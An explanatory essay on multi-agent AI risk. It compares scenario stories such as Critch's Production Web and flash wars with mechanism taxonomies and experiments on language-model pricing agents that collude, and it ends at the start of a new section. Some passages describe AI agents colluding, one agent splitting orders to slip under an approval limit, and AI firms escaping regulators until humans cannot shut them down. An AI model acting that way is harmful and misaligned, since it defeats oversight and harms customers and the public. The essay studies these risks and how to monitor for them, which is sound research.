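# Scenarios and mechanisms in the analysis of multi-agent AI risk

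## Two ways to analyse the risks of interacting AI systems

Multi-agent AI risk is the danger that interactions between AI systems cause harm, even if each system works as its makers intended. Researchers study it in two main ways. Some write a story of how a catastrophe unfolds, from a starting point to an outcome. Others examine individual causes of failure separately, such as a feedback loop between automated traders. Simulation, in which researchers run AI agents together in an artificial setting and watch what happens, combines elements of both.

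### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A multi-agent system is a set of AI systems that act with some autonomy and respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

Driverless taxis in a San Francisco car park gave a harmless example of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. In the summer of 2024, Waymo kept idle cars in a lot beside a block of flats, where they honked at each other at all hours. Neighbours said the honking peaked at about four in the morning. It had gone on for about two weeks when the Los Angeles Times published *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* gives Waymo's explanation. The company had recently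 added a feature that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it. The feature worked well on the streets, but the lot held more than two dozen Waymo cars, all following the same rule and manoeuvring in a small space. Waymo then changed the software.

No car had malfunctioned, and an engineer who tested one on an ordinary street would have found a useful safety feature and nothing to fix. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states the general point: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The paper is about agents inside a single organisation, which controls how they are all set up, so the problem does not depend on rivalry.

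Rivalry makes the risk worse. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents that faithfully serve different owners can still end up in conflict if the owners want different things. Competitors also have good reason to hide their systems from each other. Paul Scharre observed in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms. Two hostile armies therefore cannot test their systems together, as Waymo could have done by parking thirty of its cars in one place.

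### Scenarios and mechanisms

A scenario is an ordered account of specific events leading from a starting point to an outcome. A mechanism is a general cause-and-effect pattern that can produce failure in many different settings. Usage in the field is looser. Hammond and colleagues use both "mechanisms" and "risk factors" for the conditions through which failures arise. Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail, and reserve "risk" for a failure mode together with its probability and severity. Under either usage, identifying a mechanism explains how harm could occur without making any claim about its likelihood.

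The same goes for a scenario, which is why it differs from a forecast. A forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 5% chance that two states' automated weapons will exchange fire without orders before 2031. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American military officers, opened an article with a scenario in which the United States and China have a limited nuclear exchange on May 17, 2024, after a war whose cause nobody could afterwards establish. No such exchange took place. That would count against a forecaster who had given it a 60% chance, but not against the three officers, who were illustrating what could happen rather than predicting it.

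Their opening is also fiction in form. A novelist may choose events because they are gripping, but a scenario writer must be able to defend each step to the reader as something these people and machines could plausibly do.

A mathematical model is a different thing again. Hammond and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a set of equations that govern how certain quantities change over time. One real case is small enough to write down in a line. In April 2011 the Amazon price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million, because two booksellers had left their pricing to algorithms. One algorithm set its price at 1.27059 times its competitor's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's. Multiply the two figures and each full round of repricing raises the price by a factor of about 1.268:

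new price = 1.268 × old price

A book that starts at $100 passes $1 million after 39 rounds. The equation covers every starting price, whereas a scenario would follow one book on one day. It also shows that prices climb exactly when the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. If the second seller's multiplier is 0.9983, the first seller's only needs to be above roughly 1.0017. The mechanism is feedback, and the equation is one precise way to express it, but many mechanisms that matter for AI risk have no equation that anyone trusts.

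### Flash wars and autonomous economies

Two outcomes recur in this literature. One is a flash war, a rapid military escalation driven by automated systems reacting to each other before people can intervene. The term goes back at least to Alexander Velez-Green's April 2015 essay in Defense One, *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. Scharre, who worked at the same think tank as Velez-Green, brought it to a wider readership in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

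Both writers modelled the term on the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes. In Velez-Green's account, a mutual fund's automated program took 20 minutes to sell futures contracts that would normally have taken five hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them almost at once, the price plunged, and other traders left the market. The evidence is more mixed than this account suggests. Scharre noted that researchers had disputed the official explanation and that American prosecutors had charged a London trader with manipulating the market. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The analogy should therefore rest on the weaker claim that automated trading made the crash much worse.

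War also differs from finance in a way that makes it look more dangerous. In war, as Scharre put it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", whereas stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a regulator who can impose them on everyone.

An autonomous economy is a network of automated firms that trade mainly with one another and need little human input. It would grow over years, unlike a flash war, which takes minutes. The phrase is hard to credit to any one author, but the idea comes mostly from the "Production Web", a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the story among its forecasting scenarios.

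### The border example

The following case is an invention, and a deliberately simple one. Two neighbouring states, one to the west and one to the east, run automated defences along their shared border. Each system follows fixed response rules. Each state has tested its own system thoroughly and knows little about the other's. Told as a scenario, the case has five steps:

1. On a windy night a western patrol drone loses its navigation signal and drifts two kilometres into eastern airspace.
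2. Under its rules the eastern system must engage any unannounced aircraft in the border strip. It shoots the drone down within seconds.
3. Under its rules the western system must destroy any launcher that fires on western equipment. It does so, and kills three soldiers at the site.
4. The eastern system's rule for an attack on its launchers is to strike every western battery in range. Western batteries further along the border reply under their own rule, and the fighting spreads from one sector to six.
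5. Eleven minutes after the drone crossed, the two commanders get their first coherent reports. Each report shows an attack by the other side. Neither commander dares to stop first, and both governments mobilise.

The last step draws on Velez-Green, who imagined two countries whose cyber defences automatically hack back at each other. He pointed out that even officers who understood what was happening would be stuck, because whichever side stopped first would be vulnerable to the other. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania similarly worries that, without some way to halt every side at once, human involvement may only delay the escalation.

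An analyst who prefers mechanisms would write the same case as a list:

- **Feedback.** Each system's action is the other system's input, and the rules make each reply larger than the provocation. Feedback can also dampen a disturbance, as it would here if the rules called for a smaller reply each time.
- **Speed.** The systems exchange fire in seconds. People need minutes to find out what has happened.
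- **Rigid commitment.** Each state has bound itself in advance to retaliate. Hammond and colleagues explain the temptation: a threat of this kind may be credible only to the extent that no human can call it off.
- **Missing information.** The eastern system has no way to learn that the drone is lost, and neither state knows the rules that the other's system follows.

Most of these elements have already occurred together. On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery detected an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The battery was in automatic mode, so when the operator brought it to "ready", it fired. The operator either did not know this would happen or had forgotten. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. Scharre, who recounts the case, credits the operators with halting the battery before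 it could do more damage. No loop developed that night, because nothing on the other side was set to shoot back. A week earlier, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, the pilot did fire on the radar and destroyed it, but that exchange ended after one round.

The two versions of the border example are useful for different things. The story shows the order and timing of events. The losses go from equipment to lives at step 3, and a short delay in the western rule, long enough for an officer to ask about a missing drone, might have stopped the escalation there. The list includes none of this. Two states could live with all four mechanisms for thirty years without exchanging fire, and the list doesn't explain what would lead them to start.

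But the story also contains many details about wind, drones and sectors, and a reader can't tell from it which ones matter. A fishing boat or a false radar echo could have started the same fight. The list makes that obvious, and an analyst can also apply it to a stock exchange or a power grid, where the story would not help.

The two approaches are not entirely separate. To show that their risk factors overlap, Hammond and colleagues describe a short scenario in which a conflict begins with an information asymmetry, escalates through unstable dynamics, and then drags on for lack of trust.

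### Three rules of probability

Much of the argument between the two approaches turns on elementary probability. The figures here are as invented as the border.

The conjunction rule is the law that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. If the chance that a drone strays across the border this year is 50%, the chance that a drone strays *and* the eastern system fires on it is at most 50%, however naturally the shot seems to follow.

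Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. If a drone has a 50% chance of straying, and the eastern system would fire on a stray drone with a probability of 20%, the chance of both events is 50% × 20%, or 10%. The probability of a longer story is the product of each step's probability given all the steps before it.

The easiest way to find the probability of at least one of several events is to subtract the chance that none of them happens from 100%. If three unconnected borders each have a 10% chance of such a shooting this year, the chance that all three stay quiet is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one shooting is about 27%. Adding the three chances would give 30%, which is too high because it double-counts years with shootings at two borders. If the borders are connected, perhaps because all the armies bought the same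 software, the answer could lie anywhere between 10% and 30%.

So adding a step to a story never makes the story more probable, while each further route to the same disaster raises the disaster's probability or leaves it unchanged.

### Where the approaches part

Nobody in this debate disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is over three questions about how to use it.

People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Readers seem likely to make this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, when a scenario describes five steps in vivid detail. Defenders of scenarios reply that readers need the detail to find any step that could not happen.

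The exact events in the border example, with that drone on that night and those six sectors, will almost certainly never occur. But few people who tell such stories mean them literally. To estimate a story's probability, we first have to say which wider class of events it stands for, and that takes some work.

Lists of mechanisms omit how the mechanisms combine. Feedback, speed, rigid commitment and missing information may each look manageable to an analyst who studies them one at a time, but in the border example the soldiers die because all four are present on the same night.

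## The case for analysing one mechanism at a time

The most thorough attempt to divide multi-agent risk into mechanisms is the taxonomy that Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025. It identifies three failure modes, which are ways a group of agents can fail, and seven risk factors, which are conditions that make those failures more likely.

### Three failure modes

The failure modes follow from what the agents' goals are and from whether people want the agents to cooperate.

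Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone picks the same side, but two drivers who both want to avoid a crash can still collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Humans rarely share exactly the same goal. For example, two players on the same team may each want to score the winning point. A company, however, can give a hundred AI agents an identical goal.

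If the agents' goals differ but overlap, a failure to cooperate is conflict. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in which one agent could have done better without another doing worse. The fighting in the border example qualifies, because both states would have been better off ignoring one drone. So does a nuisance that Hammond and colleagues imagine, in which an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

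Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Customers benefit when sellers compete, and they lose out if the sellers' pricing programs settle on high prices instead.

The taxonomy has no entry for agents with completely opposed goals that fail to cooperate, because neither could gain except at the other's expense.

The distinction matters because better AI may not solve every kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

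### Seven risk factors

The risk factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. Missing information, for example, can cause trouble between teammates as well as rivals.

- *Information asymmetry* means that one agent knows something relevant that another does not. In one experiment, a trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market.
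- *Network effects* occur when small changes to the agents, or to the links between them, change how the whole group behaves. The authors had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly. By the eighth rewrite the figure was under 60%.
- *Selection pressures* are the ways in which training, and the choices of developers and users, favour some behaviour over other behaviour. When researchers let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next, groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among Gemini agents often fell below 60%.
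- *Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adapting to one another and the result runs away or never settles, as in the 2010 flash crash. Automated bidders can undermine an auction in this way even if its rules make honest bidding the best strategy.
- *Commitment and trust* cause problems in both directions. Agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on good deals, but agents that can make them can also make threats and bind themselves to mistakes. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", guaranteed a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, and left little chance of stopping one once something had triggered it.
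- *Emergent agency* means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. The authors imagine moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each bot's only job is to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.
- *Multi-agent security* covers the new attacks that large numbers of agents make possible, and the new targets they offer. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many weak machines together overwhelm a server that none of them could overwhelm alone.

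### Modest examples, on purpose

Hammond and colleagues set out to identify "specific mechanisms via which risks could emerge". They excluded risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way. They tied each mechanism to a real event or a published result where they could, and ran an experiment when they found neither.

They contrast this with earlier work by Andrew Critch and others, which they say offered "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes". They wanted more concrete examples on a smaller scale, which other people can check. For example, an economist can look up whether petrol got more expensive after filling stations adopted pricing software, but has no data to test a scenario about an autonomous economy in 2040.

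Analysing one mechanism at a time leaves a gap between the evidence and the worry. Garbled news articles are not a catastrophe, and the authors accept that most of the risks they describe have not emerged yet. Predicting a disaster from the articles requires assuming that the same mechanism will do far more damage once agents are more capable and control more important things. That assumption may well be true, but it is still speculation. The mechanism approach moves the speculation to a later step, where it is at least easy to see.

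### Changing one condition

The main benefit of isolating a mechanism is that researchers can change one condition, hold the others still and see what happens.

Hammond and colleagues isolated one mechanism in a simulation of drivers making way for an ambulance. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Another AI model described the scene in words, and each copy then chose a move, such as changing to the right lane or keeping its speed. The two specialised copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5.

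Like the Waymo cars, each specialised driver followed a rule that works well among drivers who share it. The harm came from putting the two drivers together with no chance to agree on a side.

The authors warn that this simple experiment may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. They also did not report a test of two copies trained on the *same* country's rules, so some of the failures could have come from the extra training rather than from the clash of conventions. The clash is still the more likely explanation, since the specialised copies often disagreed about which side to take. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how often it would cause trouble now.

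The figure of 31 out of 40 is also conditional on two such cars meeting in front of an ambulance, and the experiment does not measure how often that would happen.

Markets allow a finer separation, because economists already have a theory of what collusion depends on. Two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose each earns $10 per round while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 in that round. The other then charges the competitive price in every later round, a strategy known as a grim trigger, and both earn $6 per round.

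Let *d* be the value to a seller today of a dollar in the next round, as a fraction of a dollar. Keeping the price high for ever is worth 10 / (1 − *d*). Undercutting is worth 15 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when:

*d* ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) ≈ 0.56

A patient seller with a *d* of 0.8 will keep its price up, but an impatient one with a *d* of 0.3 will undercut, and one such seller is enough to end the arrangement. Collusion also requires more patience when a seller cannot reliably see its rival's prices, because it does not know when to retaliate and its threat to do so is less believable.

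In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The agents set prices round after round and saw their own sales and profits, but not the formula linking price to demand. The researchers made an agent patient or impatient by telling it how far ahead to maximise its profits, and they varied its access to competitors' past prices. They then tested other differences that the theory did not cover.

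| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent against a simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

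Both predictions held. The table also shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed. A researcher who had only compared identical sellers with mixed ones would have missed this distinction and might have concluded that variety protects customers. Adding competitors did not steadily lower prices either, since three sellers charged more than two did.

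This experiment isolates conditions in the market, and Keppo and colleagues say explicitly that it does not reveal what happens inside the models. Other researchers have tried to learn more about this. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into a pricing agent's written reasoning and reran the experiment from that point. The agent's prices were significantly higher than in the original run, which suggests that the reasoning helped to cause the high prices. A developer would need this kind of knowledge to retrain the model, but a competition authority can often do without it, because high prices hurt customers whatever their cause.

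### Lists for narrower settings

Other researchers have drawn up lists for particular kinds of system. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, list six failure modes for agents inside a single organisation and illustrate each with an invented case.

Four of them are fairly intuitive. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake passes unchallenged from agent to agent. For example, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and predicts sales of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and other agents then order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the lorries. In a communication failure, an engineering agent reports that an electricity substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail, and a publicity agent tells residents that they can use power as normal. Agents with a deficient theory of mind do not account for what other agents know or will do.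 Mixed motives set agents against each other even when they have the same owner. In the example, one agent tries to keep shelves full while another tries to keep cash available, and the first ends up splitting its orders into lots of $9,999 to avoid a $10,000 approval limit.

The remaining two, monoculture collapse and conformity bias, show why a careful list is useful. Both produce a group of agents that confidently agree on something false. In a monoculture, the agents make the same mistake because they run on the same underlying model, even if they never communicate, whereas with conformity bias they talk each other into it. An observer who sees only the false agreement could easily choose the wrong remedy. Giving one agent the role of critic may help against conformity, but a critic built on the same model would probably make the same mistake as the others.

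Reid and colleagues also rate how exposed different types of system are to the six failure modes. A system in which one agent delegates work to specialists is highly exposed to three of them. A system in which every agent has its own permanent job, as when each department runs its own assistant, is highly exposed to all six.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of actual failures. Experts read about 150 traces, which are logs of what a team of agents wrote and did during a task, and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The researchers then used a language model to do most of the labelling of more than 1,600 traces from seven popular systems. The categories therefore come from the roughly 150 traces that experts read, and the larger set mainly helps to show how common each failure is.

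The 14 modes fall into three groups: poor specification or design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking or stopping. An agent may ignore another agent's input, withhold data that another agent needs, or quit before the task is finished. These failures are much more mundane than an arms race, but engineers can fix them now. One targeted fix by Cemri and colleagues raised task success by 9.4%.

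Such a test is necessary because finding a supposed failure mode in a log does not prove that it did harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same 14 modes to a set of AI investigators. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, steps that looked needlessly repeated appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

The lists differ partly because they cover different settings. The 14 modes do not include market collusion, since those agents were working together on a shared task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that three of the 14 modes cannot arise among agents with separate owners and private information. One of the three is the loss of a shared conversation history, which is ruled out because each agent keeps its own records. An analyst should choose a list that fits the system being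 studied, so an army and a software company will need different ones.

### Three premises

The argument for studying mechanisms is that they recur across many possible futures, researchers can test them now, and they point to specific remedies. If all three are true, the work will be useful even if nobody can predict what will happen.

There is good evidence that one mechanism, collusion, recurs. Many German filling stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. According to Keppo and colleagues, a later version found that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software. Those programs were much simpler than language models, but language models in a laboratory also raise prices together, most readily when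 the sellers are alike.

But lessons about a mechanism in one case may be of little use in another, even if the mechanism has the same name in both. The broader the category, the less an analyst can learn from it about any particular case. For example, feedback drove up the price of the fly genetics textbook, and it also escalates the conflict in the border example. A bookseller can solve the problem by setting a maximum price, but two hostile states have no equivalent limit unless both accept one.

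Researchers can test only some mechanisms now. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, and they acknowledge that their chapter on it is the only one of the seven without a case study. Even when researchers can run experiments, models change, and a result from one may not hold for the next. Claude and Gemini agents, for example, behaved quite differently in the same cooperation game. Researchers can address this by repeating their experiments on other models, as Keppo and colleagues did with the more capable GPT-5 mini. Their main findings held.

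The best evidence on remedies comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The study placed two AI firms in a simulated market for two products, and each firm decided how much of each product to make. Firms in this setting tend to divide the market, each taking over one product. The study ran the simulation 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties. The penalties escalated from a warning to fines and suspension, and a firm that improved its behaviour could return to good standing.

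The design rests on a simple condition. If *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty and *G* is the extra profit from colluding, a firm has no reason to collude when:

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

If colluding brings in an extra $4 and there is a 20% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to be at least $20 to remove the incentive to collude. A regulator can therefore make up for weak monitoring with larger fines, or for small fines with closer monitoring.

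Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 under the penalties, so a fair amount of milder collusion remained.

This supports the premise, because knowing the mechanism led the researchers to a remedy that worked. But a written ban would also have seemed sensible to many people, and only the experiment showed that it was not. The remedy that worked also needs an authority that can watch the whole market and make firms pay.

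### Overlapping and incomplete lists

Hammond and colleagues stress that their risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In their table of 13 case studies, most cases belong to several categories. A critic could reasonably ask what it means to isolate a mechanism if real events rarely involve just one.

Some of the overlap is by design. The table has columns for the three failure modes as well as the seven risk factors, so a case in which hidden information leads to conflict ought to have at least two marks. Overlap among the risk factors makes it hard to classify cases neatly, but it is less of a problem for experiments, because researchers only need to be able to change each condition separately, even if the conditions usually occur together. Patience and access to data both affect collusion, for example, but Keppo and colleagues could vary each while holding the other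 fixed.

Because the seven factors overlap, an analyst cannot calculate the total risk by estimating the probability of a disaster involving each factor and adding the results. A disaster that involves three factors would be counted three times. The factors are a list of things to investigate, not separate shares of the total risk.

The gaps in the list are harder to excuse. Newer lists keep adding causes. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 63% of the failures collected from GitHub belonged to types that match none of the 14 modes of Cemri and colleagues. An incomplete list can still reveal a danger, since one confirmed mechanism is enough to show that a system needs fixing. But a regulator who checks all seven factors and finds nothing wrong has only some evidence of safety and has not shown that the system is safe.

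## The case for telling the whole story

Someone can know all seven risk factors and still not know how a group of AI systems could cause a catastrophe from start to finish. Andrew Critch tried to show how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a long post from March 2021 written mainly for AI researchers. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors have advanced AI. In an earlier post, Critch had urged researchers to study such situations but gave no concrete story of extinction. This one has several, and in each, humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

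### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the software can run their staff for them. Companies that hold back lose business to those that adopt it. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other. One of them develops an assistant that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, all the human workers at most of these firms have left with generous redundancy packages.

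At first few people have reason to complain, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, since competition law is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are working against human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

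Critch then tells the story again with different details.

| Version | Jobs automated first | Banks | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Management | Firms bypass them | Lose the paper trail |
| Engineering first | Engineering | Firms bypass them | Lose the paper trail |
| Banks adapt | Management | Automate themselves | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms |

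A fourth version takes months instead of years and centres on automated trading organisations that deal in a new digital currency. The ending hardly changes, and neither does the competitive pressure to produce, which in every version puts whoever automates too slowly at a disadvantage.

### Whoever takes the steps

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop that person alone.

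He suggests that a feedback loop keeps such a process going. Suppose a firm in the Production Web insists that a human approve every deal. It closes fewer deals than its rivals, and then it either drops the rule or shrinks. Either way, more production shifts to firms that don't wait for humans, and this makes the firms that still wait lose even more business.

This affects which remedies are likely to work. Someone who thinks about one agent at a time will want to give every AI system a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge. Critch supports that, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure and give firms more cooperative ways to deal with each other. Shutting down one reckless company would achieve little if another took over its customers. He admits that nobody has worked out what a tolerable level of competition would be. He doesn't think all such processes are bad.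 For example, he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation, because the competition would help oversight keep up with the technology.

Varying the details of a story is therefore a way to find a mechanism. In the pricing experiments, Keppo and colleagues changed one condition and held the others constant. Critch changes one detail after another, keeps the ending the same, and looks for what all the versions share.

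He does the same with a flash war, and the result is more surprising. Two countries watch each other's arsenals, and each has promised to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically. In the other, people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Keeping a human in the loop, many people's first idea for a safeguard, does nothing here because the human has orders to do what the machine would have done. In both versions, each country deters a huge threat by making one of its own.

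The stories differ from an experiment, though, because Critch decided how they would end, whereas Keppo and colleagues did not know what prices their agents would charge. The only evidence that all the versions lead to extinction is that readers find each of them believable. Critch also never tells a version in which competition is weak. If people plausibly kept control in that version, we would have much better grounds for blaming competition. One reviewer, who has made everyone they mentor study the post, still found some of its assumptions unconvincing. In the stories, much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt.

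### "But how?"

Critch later wrote a set of stories with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The stories are meant for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen.

It is a common question. *TASRA* (2023), an earlier taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell, cites a video in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng called for concrete cases. In *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, the research group AI Impacts lists the shortage of realistic scenarios among general arguments against worrying about AI.

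Some people who worry about AI risk reply that it doesn't matter how a catastrophe would happen. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a sceptic's post from July 2025, describes their favourite analogy, which is that you can be sure Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without knowing which moves he will play. That is a reasonable answer if the danger is a single superior opponent who is trying to win, but a poor one for the Production Web, where nobody is trying to kill anybody. In that scenario, we have no reason to expect the outcome until someone explains how events would lead to it.

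Critch and Tsimerman sort every possible omnicide into five categories. An omnicide is unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise, its category depends on whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI had that intention. An intention to kill *some* people is enough if almost everyone dies as a result. A border war that grew until it killed nearly everyone would therefore count as intentional, even if neither government wanted that outcome.

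In the story about states, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a war. Drones replace soldiers, and AI systems take over command of the drones because people cannot direct tens of millions of them at once. Governments program their red lines into the fleets, and leaders tighten those rules during negotiations to look tough. Then someone crosses a red line, the automated response crosses one of the other side's more serious red lines, and the fighting escalates. For leaders who want to stop it, doing so is difficult and makes them look weak at home. The conflict spreads around the world and kills almost everyone.

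In the drone story, governments adopt dangerous rules and keep making them stricter because toughness is popular and lost trade has removed a reason for restraint. In the border example, the two states simply had such rules, and feedback, speed, rigid commitment and missing information don't explain why any government would adopt them or keep making them stricter. But the end of the drone story lacks detail. Critch and Tsimerman get from many automated conflicts to the death of nearly all humans in about two sentences, and most wars stop long before that.

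The five categories cover every case by definition. We could divide all fires into arson and accidents in the same way, without knowing anything about fires. The stories may leave cases out, because each is only one example from its category. For example, a treaty against programmed red lines might make the drone story impossible and still leave many other ways for states to start a war that kills everyone.

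Some disasters may not suit a story. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, describes several kinds of bad outcome. The author guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess", in which many factors do damage and no single event or cause stands out. A writer who needs a clear chain of events will tend to leave out this kind of outcome.

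### What the details are for

Defenders of full stories say that writing one exposes missing steps, tests whether the parts fit together in order, shows how people and institutions would respond, and gives readers a shared understanding of the danger.

The argument about missing steps dates back at least to the 1960s, when Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* observed that abstract thinkers tend to skip details because no particular set seems worth the trouble. Working through even a few arbitrary cases can therefore teach them a lot. AI Impacts built a procedure around the same idea in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Participants write a story about the future of AI, ask others what is unrealistic about it, and revise it until few objections remain. One aim is to check whether an abstract view has even one plausible concrete version. The procedure works best when the critics don't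 share the author's assumptions, because critics who do may stop objecting too soon.

Order matters because some steps depend on others. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. When the writers got to the agreement in the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to it, because much of the necessary technology did not exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their view of which policies are urgent now. A list of good policies could have included both the pause and the verification technology without anyone noticing which had to come first.

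A writer can still cheat by choosing the ending in advance and working backwards. Kokotajlo (2021) complains in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories are written this way. He instead wrote 2022 first, took it as given, and then asked what 2023 would be like. Critch's versions of the Production Web have nearly identical endings, which makes them look more like the stories Kokotajlo complains about.

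Many stories fail in how they portray institutions. The announcement *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* gives a sample criticism: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The AI Futures Project tells writers to ask at each stage whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If a country in the story could gain by breaking a treaty and doesn't, the writer needs to explain why. One reader objected, correctly, that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The group accepts that people don't always pursue their own interests, but it wants writers to state the reason. Plausible institutions are also one reason *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* finds the scenario "AI 2027" more realistic than a story in which one AI suddenly escapes and takes over.

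The argument about shared understanding is more political. Critch and Tsimerman think that preventing omnicide takes a degree of *common knowledge*, meaning that people must know the danger is plausible and know that others know it too. Ten officials could each worry privately about automated escalation but say nothing, because nobody wants to be the one who brings up killer robots. If they have all read the same story, it is easier for one of them to mention it. But a vivid story could also convince all ten of something false.

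### Why would loyal companies harm their owners?

The comments under Critch's post are a good test of these claims. Several commenters specialised in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Two of them, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, could not see how the ending followed from the beginning.

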